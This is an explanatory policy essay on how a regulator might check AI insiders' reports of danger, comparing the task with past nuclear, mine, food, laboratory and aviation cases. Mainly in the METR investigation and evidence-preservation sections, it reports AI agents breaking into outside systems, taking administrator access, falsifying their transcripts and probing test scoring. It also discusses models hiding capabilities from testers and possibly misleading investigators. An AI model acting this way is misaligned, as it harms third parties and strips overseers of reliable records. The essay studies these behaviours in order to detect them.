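Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose the official could interview one more manager, whose answer would either double the odds or halve them. The probability would move from 29% to either 45% or 17%. Both are above the 10% needed for a pause, so the official should not delay the pause for the interview. The same interview would be very useful for deciding whether to order a long halt, because 45% is above the threshold for a long halt and 17% is below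 it.

Most organizations take much longer than a day to close a case. In NAVEX's data, the median organization took 28 days in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. Few of those cases were emergencies, but a regulator that plans to wait for better evidence should know who will produce it and when.

### Claims of enormous harm

The decision rule seems to have an absurd consequence. Suppose a report alleges a harm so large that B is a million instead of 9. The threshold for a short pause falls to about one in a million, and the threshold for the long halt to six in a million. Officials could hardly ever be that sure a tip was false, so anyone could stop any developer by emailing them a description of a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large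 return.

The argument is right that higher stakes should lower the threshold. If acting would prevent ten times as much harm as in the earlier example, so that B is 90, even the long halt needs a probability of only about 6%, and one good report would be enough. Stopping a model that has a 29% chance of causing a catastrophe is not absurd, but letting the reporter choose B is a problem.

A reporter can write "billions" as easily as "fifty", so the number of deaths in a report is almost no evidence about the number of deaths to expect. The regulator has to estimate B from what the reporter observed. The network engineer's 14 connections, for example, might mean an escape or only a software update, and B should be an average over these explanations, weighted by how likely each one is. A developer could just as easily claim that the pause will delay a cancer cure and cause a million deaths,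 and officials should treat that number with the same suspicion.

Very large disasters are also usually rarer than small ones. If a harm a thousand times larger is a thousand times less likely, the expected harm is no greater, and the report of the larger harm deserves no extra priority. But the probability may not fall that fast. Software is easy to copy, so a model that can break into one hospital's computers may be able to break into a thousand hospitals' computers. The reply is weakest here, and people who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is will disagree about how far to rely on it.

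A stronger reply is that if people learn that a frightening enough claim always stops a developer, competitors, activists and angry former employees will have a reason to make one. If the share of sound models that attract such a report rises from 2% to 20%, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 2, and the probability of danger after a report drops from 29% to 4%. That is too low to justify even the short pause in the original example.

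Some evidence suggests that rewards need not attract false claims. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, which matters most in industries such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere, yet the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare. But those rewards go only to people whose claims succeed, often after years. Someone who wants to hurt a developer succeeds on the day an emergency order takes effect, before anyone has checked the claim.

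False alarms also weaken later warnings. After several pauses that turn up nothing, judges may demand more evidence, companies may resist more and the public may stop listening. C should include this harm. In the original example, at a probability of 29%, the short pause is worthwhile only if C is below about 3.7. If the damage to the regulator's credibility adds 3 to the direct harm of 1, C is 4, and the official should not order the pause on that report alone.

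Enormous stakes justify small steps. Calling the reporter, or asking the company to preserve its logs, might have a C of 0.01, which puts the threshold near 0.1% even when B is only 9. A wild claim of mass death may deserve a call within the hour, but it should not lead to an order until the call produces something an investigator can check.

### Numbers that nobody has

No one knows the right prior probability for any of the dangers that AI insiders report. Officials could run the calculation with the lowest and highest prior probabilities they find believable. The uncertainty matters only if the two results lead to different decisions, in which case officials know to debate the prior.

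Likelihood ratios should become easier to estimate as reports accumulate, but only if somebody records false alarms and missed dangers. The California Attorney General's yearly summaries could show how many reports arrive. Calculating the share of reports that are substantiated would also require the outcome of each investigation, and estimating a likelihood ratio would require a rough estimate of how many real dangers nobody reported.

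More data cannot settle how to weigh B and C against each other. The loss from a mistaken order falls mostly on one company and its customers, while the harm from a missed danger could fall on people with no connection to the company. The formula gives equal weight to a unit of either, and it treats a small chance of an irreversible disaster as equal to a large chance of a moderate loss with the same average. A legislature might reasonably reject either assumption. If it gives an agency the power to stop a model without deciding how to weigh these harms, the official who receives the report will have to decide.

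## Checking a report within hours or days

When a report says where to look, sending someone to check the records is faster than arguing about the right prior. The network engineer's invented report about test job 7731 gives three record numbers to look up. According to the product designer's letter, the company may release the same model on Friday, so a regulator who received both on Monday has about four days to check them.

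### Before the company prepares its answer

The official should first take the original log file the engineer already has, record who handed it over and when, and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. The company will then find it hard to argue that the regulator edited the evidence. Sending the engineer back for more files is usually unwise, because copying them could expose the engineer, and the regulator can demand the same files from the company.

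The agency then needs to instruct the developer to preserve its records, on the same day if it has the power to do so. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and a model under test can damage them too. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI copied the message board that its agents had used during the Hugging Face attack. Agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that stored the board by July 19, so METR's investigators could not rule out that agents had changed or deleted some messages, though they thought it unlikely.

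The instruction should cover logs, transcripts of agents' actions, staff messages about the test, and checkpoints (saved copies of the model from particular moments). It should also require the company to keep the model in a form evaluators can run. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which was sensible for security but meant METR could not test it.

That same evening, the official can compare the claim with what the company has published and filed. If the company promised in its safety framework that models under test have no route to the internet, the 14 connections contradict that promise. If the company has already told California's Office of Emergency Services about job 7731, the event happened, but the company did not conceal it from the state. A missing report proves little, because SB 53 does not require companies to report most incidents that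 hurt nobody.

### Logs, colleagues and outsiders

Inspectors should copy the logs themselves, or watch the company do it, and ask for more than one kind of log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning, but recommends treating all of it as untrusted, because an agent that can break into other systems may be able to alter its own record. The job's transcript, the firewall's log and the cloud provider's traffic data come from different machines, so falsifying all three consistently would be much harder than falsifying one.

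Alerts are especially useful for checking a claim of concealment, because their records establish when the company knew. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

Inspectors should interview colleagues separately, on the same day if possible, and let each person describe the shift before showing anyone a document. They need to learn what each witness saw and who told that witness the rest.

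Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI rules favor interviews partly because they need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, lists staff interviews and whistleblower programs among six ways to check that a country is keeping to a treaty. Both rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. Published credits name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But the reliability of interviews is unclear, according to the paper, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Perhaps only a dozen people know about a single test, so an official checking one incident may have a harder time than treaty inspectors looking for a secret training program. Automation could further reduce the number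 of people who know.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. One is to require signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions. A regulator could adapt this to a single incident. If the company denies that job 7731 reached the internet, the regulator could require the people who ran the test, the network and the security desk to each sign the denial. An employee who would stay quiet about a false denial might still refuse to sign it.

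Scher also lists polygraphs because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors, which governments could abuse. Investigators making an urgent check have little need to settle this disagreement, since comparing a witness's account with the log is a better test than a polygraph.

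Outsiders may hold the best evidence because the accused company cannot edit it. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's analysis of its own systems found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

A victim's records are weaker evidence of who was responsible. Moody (2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki made an account whose name looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Someone who had only the wiki's list of edits might have blamed the administrator. The developer's records can connect the outside event to a particular model, and if they match the victim's records, the official has corroboration.

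In the engineer's case, one call to the owner of the outside address might be enough. If the owner distributes software and has a record of 14 ordinary downloads, job 7731 was probably fetching an update. The company should still explain why someone switched off the firewall rule.

### Repeating a test

An incident happens at a particular time on particular machines, which usually log it automatically. People also respond with tickets, messages and meetings, so a manager who wants to hide the incident has many records to remove. A dangerous capability may leave no trace except the record of the test that revealed it. The transcript in the biologist's report, for example, could prove that the model once coached a novice through growing a virus, but finding out whether it would do so again requires a new test.

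Independent evaluators should start with the same checkpoint, tools and prompts as the original testers. Someone who knows enough virology and took no part in the first test should judge the answers. If the model gives the same help, the evaluators have confirmed that it can provide that help, but not that a novice could use it in a real laboratory.

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The evaluators may write worse prompts, or leave on a safety filter that the original testers had switched off. The model may recognize the test and withhold the coaching. The evaluators could also be unlucky. Suppose a dangerous model gives the full coaching in one attempt out of 20, and a harmless one never does. Ten attempts on the dangerous model would all fail about 60% of the time. A regulator who initially put the probability of danger at 29% would still put it at about 20% after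 ten failures, well above the 10% that justified a short pause in the earlier example.

A hundred failures would bring the probability below 1%, but only if the evaluators tested the model as well as the company did. If they left the filter on every time, the last 90 failures would barely lower the probability.

### Hearing the developer's explanation

The company may have an innocent explanation that nobody outside could guess. Officials should hear it before they order anything longer than a short pause. They should also ask for documents that must exist if the explanation is true. If job 7731 was an authorized security exercise, for instance, there should be a record of its approval from before November 12.

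A developer's honest denial can still be wrong if its search missed evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company thought its models could have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

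If a company says it searched its logs and found nothing, an official should ask which logs it searched and how it chose them. When the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating more closely, and then inspecting more intrusively. They reserve precautionary pauses for extreme cases.

### What would settle each kind of report

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates. A company that resists could turn days into months.

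| Kind of report | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | Matching records of the event from separate systems, and proof that managers knew and did not report it when they had to | Complete records without the event, or a dated report to the right authority | The developer, its cloud provider, any victim and the state office that receives reports | Hours to a few days for the event; weeks for who knew what |
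| Dangerous capability | The original transcript, and the same result in an independent test | A serious flaw in the first test, together with repeated failures in good new ones | The developer's testers, outside evaluators and subject experts | A day for the transcript; days or weeks for new tests |
| Missing safeguard | A live setting that contradicts the published framework, or a monitor that misses a harmless trial violation | A settings history without gaps, and a monitor that catches the trial violation | The developer's engineers; the framework is public | Hours to two days |
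| General warning | Nothing directly, though records may confirm particular events behind it | Nothing directly | The reporter and colleagues | One call to look for a specific claim; a forecast may take years |

If a report says a safeguard is missing, such as a monitor on AI agents, inspectors should test for it as well as read the settings page. They could have a harmless agent attempt something the monitor should flag and see whether an alert arrives. An alert would show that the monitor works now, but inspectors would still need the settings history, because the company could have switched the monitor on after learning of the investigation.

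### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented check of this kind began without a government order. On July 29, 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, work at its offices. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. It left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended and how well the company was investigating itself. A regulator deciding on an emergency order would need to know about the safeguards and the breach.

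The investigators had planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they kept finding gaps in the material.

| Visit | What they examined | What they had learned by the end |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285 agents' transcripts and, late on the last day, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same material, with more time | The main subjects of the messages, and that most of the relevant agent activity was missing from the transcripts |
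| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Most of the sequence of events, and that some agents had falsified parts of their records |

The investigators measured the gap by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. The gap need not reflect bad faith, because OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

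With the larger set, the investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which an earlier automated search had missed. Every case they found was a small experiment, but they acknowledged that they could have missed better-hidden ones. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

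The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems directly. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors in its analysis that took the investigators some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

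METR published its report on August 26, four weeks after the first visit. That visit produced no confident conclusions even though the company cooperated, which is discouraging for an official with a five-day pause, but the investigators were trying to reconstruct the behavior of over a thousand agents. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that full investigations might take weeks or months, while narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. An official should use a short pause to find out whether the event happened and whether its cause is still in place, and leave the agents' motives for later.

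### When several witnesses are really one

Inspectors should trace each account back to someone who watched the event or a machine that recorded it. When people cannot remember or will not say who told them, shared mistakes can help show where an account came from. If two accounts date the connections to November 11 but the log records them on November 12, one account probably came from the other.

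Press reports also need checking for shared sources. Two newspapers that each cite "a person familiar with the matter" may be relying on the same person, whom neither will name. A later article corroborates an earlier one only if it contains something the earlier source could not have supplied, such as a document or a victim's own records.

Formal investigations can overlap too. OpenAI and METR published reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR had worked from OpenAI's data, so where the two reports agree, an official has two readings of much the same evidence.

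A flawed evaluation is harder to notice, because every witness may be honest and have read the result firsthand. If ten employees see a score suggesting that a model can break into well-defended software, and the test was faulty, all ten will be misled. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, had this kind of weakness. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so a pass on one of those would suggest cheating or a scoring error rather than skill.

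An eleventh employee reading the same faulty score would add nothing, but an evaluator using different tasks and a different scoring method probably would.

### What inspectors may be unable to reach

The accused company controls most of the evidence. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find weak reasoning, but it is unlikely to uncover an incident the company left out. Inspectors who choose their own samples depend less on the company's honesty and on its competence at searching its own files.

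Few people are qualified to do this work. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and developers employ many of them. A state agency will often have to borrow evaluators from groups like METR, which rely on good relations with the companies. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators would face less of that pressure if they worked for a regulator with a legal right to enter.

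Trade secrets limit what investigators can publish more than what they can see. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version. A regulator could accept a similar arrangement as long as its own inspectors saw everything. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a developer's code and report only whether it breaks a rule, so human inspectors would not learn how the company builds its models. That might work for checking a report that a monitor is missing, but someone would still have to confirm that the system had reviewed the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

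Colleagues may be afraid to talk. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Koch. The reason for the firings is disputed, but other employees may now think it safer to give inspectors short answers.

A precise request can also reveal who made the report. If inspectors ask for job 7731 and ticket 4410, the company can check who has opened those records. Inspectors can more safely request records of every outside connection from every test job in November, along with all firewall changes and closed security tickets, and then find the three records among them. They should interview the engineer in the same way as everyone else on that shift, and also interview people from a few other shifts. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between inspectors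 and employees to make whistleblowers harder to suppress. If such meetings were routine, an interview prompted by a report would attract little attention.

Broad requests take longer to answer, so by Thursday the regulator may have to choose between naming the job, which could identify the engineer, and letting the Friday release go ahead unchecked. Much of the harm from being identified would fall on the engineer, so the official should call the engineer before choosing.

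## How other safety regulators have acted on insider reports

Regulators of mines, reactors, food factories, laboratories and aircraft have handled workers' warnings for decades. In the cases below, whenever an agency restricted or stopped something, a worker's complaint had prompted its own staff to inspect first, and their findings supported the order. The agencies differed most in how long they took to start investigating, from a few days to almost a year.

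### A miner's right to an inspection

American mine law sets out this pattern most clearly. Under section 103(g) of the Mine Act (*30 USC 813*), miners can demand an immediate inspection by signed notice, usually through their representative, if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger or a breach of a safety standard. The operator gets a copy without the miner's name. If the notice alleges an imminent danger, officials must tell the operator at once. The operator can then get people out before the inspector arrives, but can also use the time to tidy up the mine.

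The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which enforces the act, also accepts informal complaints. MSHA's *Hazardous Condition Complaint Procedures Handbook* tells staff to investigate hazard complaints promptly, however they arrive. A filing on OMB.report describes an exception for formal notices about a condition that clearly would not be a violation or an imminent danger even if it existed. An AI regulator could use the same test, because an official can apply it the day a report arrives, without visiting the site or deciding whether the worker is right.

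Under section 107(a) of the US Mine Act, a complaint alone is not enough to close a mine. An inspector must first find an imminent danger during an inspection or investigation. The inspector must then determine how far the danger extends and order the operator to withdraw people from that area. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook* defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. A condition can qualify even if the operator has broken no rule. FMSHRC (1991), the commission that hears mine operators' appeals, reviewed an order at Utah's Cottonwood Mine that did not charge the company with violating any safety standard.

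Inspectors can also withdraw miners because of serious violations. In March 2010, MSHA inspected a Massey Energy mine without warning after a complaint. According to the Department of Labor, inspectors found poor ventilation, a build-up of combustible material, and a place where the company had mined 8 feet past the 20-foot limit in its roof plan. They issued eight withdrawal orders, which stopped production in the affected sections until inspectors had confirmed the repairs.

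An inspector can check with a tape measure whether a cut is 28 feet deep. But the right to an inspection does not guarantee that it will be done well. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Coal Mine Hazardous Condition Complaint Process Should Be Strengthened* (2006) called for improvements to the complaint process four years before the Massey inspection.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

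At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a panel of managers reviews each allegation, normally within 30 days, or much sooner if the alleged danger is urgent. The panel can send inspectors, open an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing, or ask the company to investigate and reply in writing. If public safety requires it, the NRC can make an order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

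On March 24, 1987, a regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The tip presumably came from someone at the plant, since few other people could have seen this. On March 31, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refueling.

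NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes the order as based on "initial findings". NRC investigators had found that over at least five months, control room staff had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and that shift supervisors knew or should have known. Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) confirms that the agency validated the tip before issuing the order. The full investigation took until December.

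The plant's record made the tip easier to believe. In June 1985 an NRC inspector had seen an operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year later the NRC proposed a $200,000 fine over a series of errors by other operators.

Having inspectors at the plant had not solved the problem. *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a story that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector, though the story had passed through three people before it reached the agency.

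Thomas Murley of the NRC later explained the order to Maryland's members of Congress. The agency could no longer find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, so it treated continued operation as an immediate threat and did not have to show that an accident was about to happen.

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, plant changes and its share of a $1.25 million fine (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators. Unit 2 restarted in May 1989 and Unit 3 that December (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). At a meeting with the NRC, the company blamed poor management at the plant and did not deny that operators had slept (NRC, *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom*, 1987). A week's investigation had therefore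 been enough to get the main fact right, but fixing the cause took more than two years.

### An anonymous letter about Maine Yankee

A flaw in a computer simulation is harder to recognize than a sleeping operator. In December 1995, an anonymous writer claiming to be an employee alleged that engineers had manipulated simulations to hide weaknesses in the emergency cooling system of the Maine Yankee nuclear plant, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*. The company had used those simulations to get permission to run the reactor at higher power.

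The NRC received the allegations on December 4 and sent a team to the engineering firm's offices on December 11. The team spent four days reading documents and interviewing employees. It could ask specific questions because the NRC had approved the simulation program in 1989 with twelve conditions, several of which required the company to justify its choices in writing. The team found that the company had not submitted those justifications (NRC order, Federal Register, 1996).

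The letter also accused the firm of hiding how high the pressure inside the reactor's containment building could rise in an accident. The building's design limit was 55 pounds per square inch. The plant's rules allowed a starting pressure of 3 pounds, at which the calculated peak exceeded the limit. With a starting pressure of 2 pounds, the calculated peak was 54.8.

The plant was already shut for repairs, and the company agreed not to restart it until the NRC had finished its review. On January 3, 1996, the NRC issued an order, effective immediately, that limited the reactor to its original power level, about 90% of the higher one, and the starting pressure to 2 pounds. The letter had not questioned the plant's safety at the original power level. The order left the accusation of deliberate wrongdoing for later, which allowed the NRC to act within a month.

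Anyone affected, other than the company, could ask to set aside the order's immediate effect by arguing that it rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The company had already agreed to the limits, so the order was easier to defend than one against a company that resisted.

The letter was partly right. According to NRC's *EA-96-299* (1998), the program could not analyze the full range of small pipe breaks. It stopped working at breaks of 0.35 square feet, although an older program had put the worst small break at about 0.5. But after much more analysis, the company showed that the gap had no actual safety consequence, because a larger break set the plant's limits. NRC investigators thought the failures were willful, but the agency's staff accepted that the company had acted in good faith.

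In hindsight, the reactor would have been safe from this flaw at full power. The order was still reasonable, because nobody could show that in January 1996, and a 10% power cut was a small restriction while they found out. A wider inspection later that year found other problems, including a cut wire, apparently unnoticed since 1991, that would have stopped an emergency pump from starting automatically. The NRC concluded that the plant had adequate safety margins at the lower power level but that the company had not shown it could run safely at the higher one. The plant shut down in December 1996 and never reopened.

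### Abbott's infant formula plant

A regulator acted far too slowly at Abbott Laboratories' plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and the eventual shutdown hurt people who depended on the plant. It produced roughly a sixth of the country's infant formula, because Abbott had about 40% of the US market and made about 40% of its US supply there.

On February 16, 2021, a former employee's lawyer sent a complaint to the Department of Labor, which forwarded it three days later to a whistleblower inbox at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The job of monitoring that inbox was vacant, and someone filling in archived the complaint by mistake. FDA staff found it in June 2022, after a press inquiry, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

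FDA inspectors routinely inspected Abbott's plant in September 2021, while the complaint was in the archive, and did not know that a former employee had accused the company of specific failures. A 34-page report from the whistleblower alleged that Abbott had falsified records and released untested formula, according to DeLauro's House office. Abbott told Fortune (2022) that it had investigated the February complaint and could not confirm the allegations.

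The lawyer tried again in October, sending copies of the complaint to seven FDA officials by courier and to some of them by e-mail. District staff acknowledged the e-mail on October 21, but the agency's top leaders did not receive the complaint until February 14, 2022. The FDA blamed the delay on the lack of a procedure for passing complaints to senior officials and on probable staff shortages in its mailroom during the pandemic.

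FDA staff interviewed the whistleblower on December 22 and told Abbott on December 30 that they would inspect the plant on January 3. They postponed the visit because Abbott reported a COVID-19 outbreak. They arrived on January 31, which was 102 days after the agency acknowledged the October complaint.

Within a week, swabs showed signs of *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants. By February 15 the FDA had confirmed it in parts of the plant that did not touch the formula. Abbott stopped production and announced a recall on February 17. Most of the delay came before the inspection. Inspectors then needed about two weeks to find enough to change the company's mind.

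The FDA did not order the shutdown or the recall. In May Abbott agreed to a court-approved settlement that set conditions for resuming formula production at the plant. The agency had the power to force a recall but lacked adequate procedures for using it. The HHS Office of Inspector General still lists its recommendation on those procedures as open on its web page for the audit, with an update due in October 2026.

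The closure made a national shortage worse. Supply problems and stockpiling during the pandemic had already reduced stocks (Chapman, 2026, *Abbott agrees to settlement over closure of largest baby formula plant*). The plant also made special formulas for babies with metabolic disorders, who could not easily switch brands. If senior officials had read the complaint in October, they might have had months to arrange other supplies before the plant closed.

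Whether the plant made any baby sick remains in dispute. The FDA counted four infants who were hospitalized with *Cronobacter* infections after consuming formula from the plant. Two of them died. Genetic tests found no match between bacteria from the plant and bacteria from sick infants, but investigators did not have samples from every infant. The FDA also told staff to collect only unopened containers of products that Abbott had not recalled. The inspector general warned that this could have prevented the agency from finding a link.

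A factory can be unsafe without having caused a particular illness, so the whistleblower's complaint could still be true despite the missing match. In September 2026 Abbott agreed to pay more than $384 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly made formula in conditions that posed a substantial risk of contamination, according to Reuters' *Abbott to pay $384 million over contaminated infant formula allegations* (2026). Abbott says the settlement is not a finding of fault. The Justice Department had ended its criminal investigation by June, according to Best's *US criminal probe into Abbott infant-formula plant closed* (2026).

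An AI regulator could easily fix the simplest failure by naming someone to read every report and a deputy to cover absences. According to Michigan Public (2024), the FDA agreed with the audit's findings and created a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had worked in its laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. She reported that the company discarded inconvenient quality-control results and gave patients unreliable test results.

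CMS inspectors visited the laboratory in Newark, California, within days and returned in November. On January 25, 2016, the agency told Theranos that the inspectors had found problems posing "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". The most serious finding concerned blood tests, including one that doctors use to set doses of a blood thinner. If the result was wrong, patients could bleed or develop clots.

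Even then, CMS gave Theranos ten days to show that it had fixed the problems, rather than closing the laboratory immediately. In July 2016, after finding the company's answers inadequate, CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos had already voided two years of results from its own testing machines, and it closed its laboratories that October.

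Cheung's letter helped inspectors know what to ask for, and CMS sent them quickly. But about four months passed between the first visit and the finding of immediate jeopardy, while patients and doctors still had results they could not trust. An agency in that position could at least warn doctors to repeat important tests elsewhere while it finishes its report.

### Boeing's 787

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024 and went public that April. He said that Boeing had taken shortcuts in fastening together parts of the 787 Dreamliner's fuselage, and that this could shorten the plane's life and eventually make it break apart in flight (Rose, 2024, *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*). His lawyer said the shortcuts affected nearly 1,000 of Boeing's 787s and about 400 of its 777s (KREM, *Boeing whistleblower warns of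 'shortcuts' in 787, 777 Dreamliner production*).

The FAA confirmed that it was investigating but did not ground the planes. Boeing rejected the claims. Its engineers told reporters that they had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the 44,000 in its design life, without finding signs of fatigue. The test is good evidence about the design, but it cannot show how workers assembled the other planes.

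The FAA does not appear to have published its findings. Salehpour's lawyer was still demanding them in June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. News of the demand came on the day an Air India 787 crashed, killing more than 260 people. The crash does not support Salehpour's claim, because Indian investigators' preliminary report described both engines losing fuel just after takeoff, not a failure of the fuselage.

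In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for all new 787s, citing eight months of data on production quality. The decision suggests the agency is satisfied with how Boeing builds the planes now, but it does not address Salehpour's claim about planes already in service.

Boeing acted faster on a different report about the 787. A worker told the company that colleagues appeared to have skipped inspections and recorded them as complete, and Boeing told the FAA in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the head of the 787 program thanked the worker in an e-mail to staff. It is much easier to check whether someone did an inspection on a particular day than whether a joint will fail after twenty years.

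Salehpour described a harm that would develop slowly, so the FAA had reason to investigate before deciding whether to ground the fleet. But the slow pace of the harm hardly justifies leaving passengers without a public answer more than two years later.

### Has an agency acted on an insider's word alone?

None of these agencies stopped an operation based only on a worker's report. Peach Bottom came closest, with an order only a week after the tip, but investigators used that week to confirm the tip.

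| Case | From report to first official check | What officials found | What followed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey mine, 2010 | Prompt surprise inspection | Poor ventilation and roof violations | Eight withdrawal orders | Lost production until re-inspection |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Less than a week | Operators had slept on duty for months | Immediate shutdown order | About $250 million |
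| Maine Yankee, 1995–96 | 7 days | Missing justifications for a safety analysis | Immediate order limiting power | About 10% of the reactor's power |
| Abbott, 2021–22 | 102 days from the October complaint | *Cronobacter* in the plant | Company closed the plant and recalled formula | A worse national shortage |
| Theranos, 2015–16 | Days | Unreliable blood testing | Revocation of the laboratory's certificate | Loss of the testing business |
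| Boeing 787, from 2024 | Unclear | No published findings | No grounding | Continued uncertainty about planes in service |

Six famous cases don't prove that it has never happened. If an official closed a small workshop for an afternoon because of a phone call, there would probably be little public record of it, especially if the caller turned out to be wrong.

Clearer examples exist outside regulators' orders. Federal rules require offshore oil companies to let anyone on a rig stop work if they see an imminent danger. Airlines sometimes divert flights because of an anonymous bomb threat. In both situations, people can usually check the danger and resume within hours, and ignoring a real danger may kill everyone nearby.

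An AI developer could give its own staff a similar power over some tests. A network engineer who sees an agent reaching an outside server could disconnect the agent first and investigate afterwards. The power would be less useful in a dispute about whether a model might help someone make a virus, because nobody could settle that before the next shift.

### Where AI is different

Mine safety regulators, nuclear regulators and the FDA had the legal power to enter sites and staff trained to inspect them. Even so, the FDA had only 19 full-time staff working on infant formula in fiscal year 2021, five of them in the office that conducts inspections. AI regulators would start with less experience and few independent experts to call on. An agency that started looking for experts only after receiving an urgent report could spend the first week hiring them.

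AI inspectors also have fewer agreed standards to apply. MSHA could compare a 28-foot cut with a 20-foot limit, and the NRC could compare a calculated pressure with a limit of 55 pounds. For AI, the nearest equivalent is often the developer's own published safety framework. Inspectors can therefore check a report of a missing monitor against a standard much more easily than a report of a dangerous capability.

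An inspector may also see nothing wrong on site. A swab can find bacteria in a factory, but a room of servers looks the same whether the model running on them is harmless or dangerous. Maine Yankee is the most useful comparison because the plant was shut and the alleged danger existed only in a calculation about a future accident. The NRC's team could check whether the company had supplied the analysis that justified running at higher power, and did not have to simulate every possible accident before acting.

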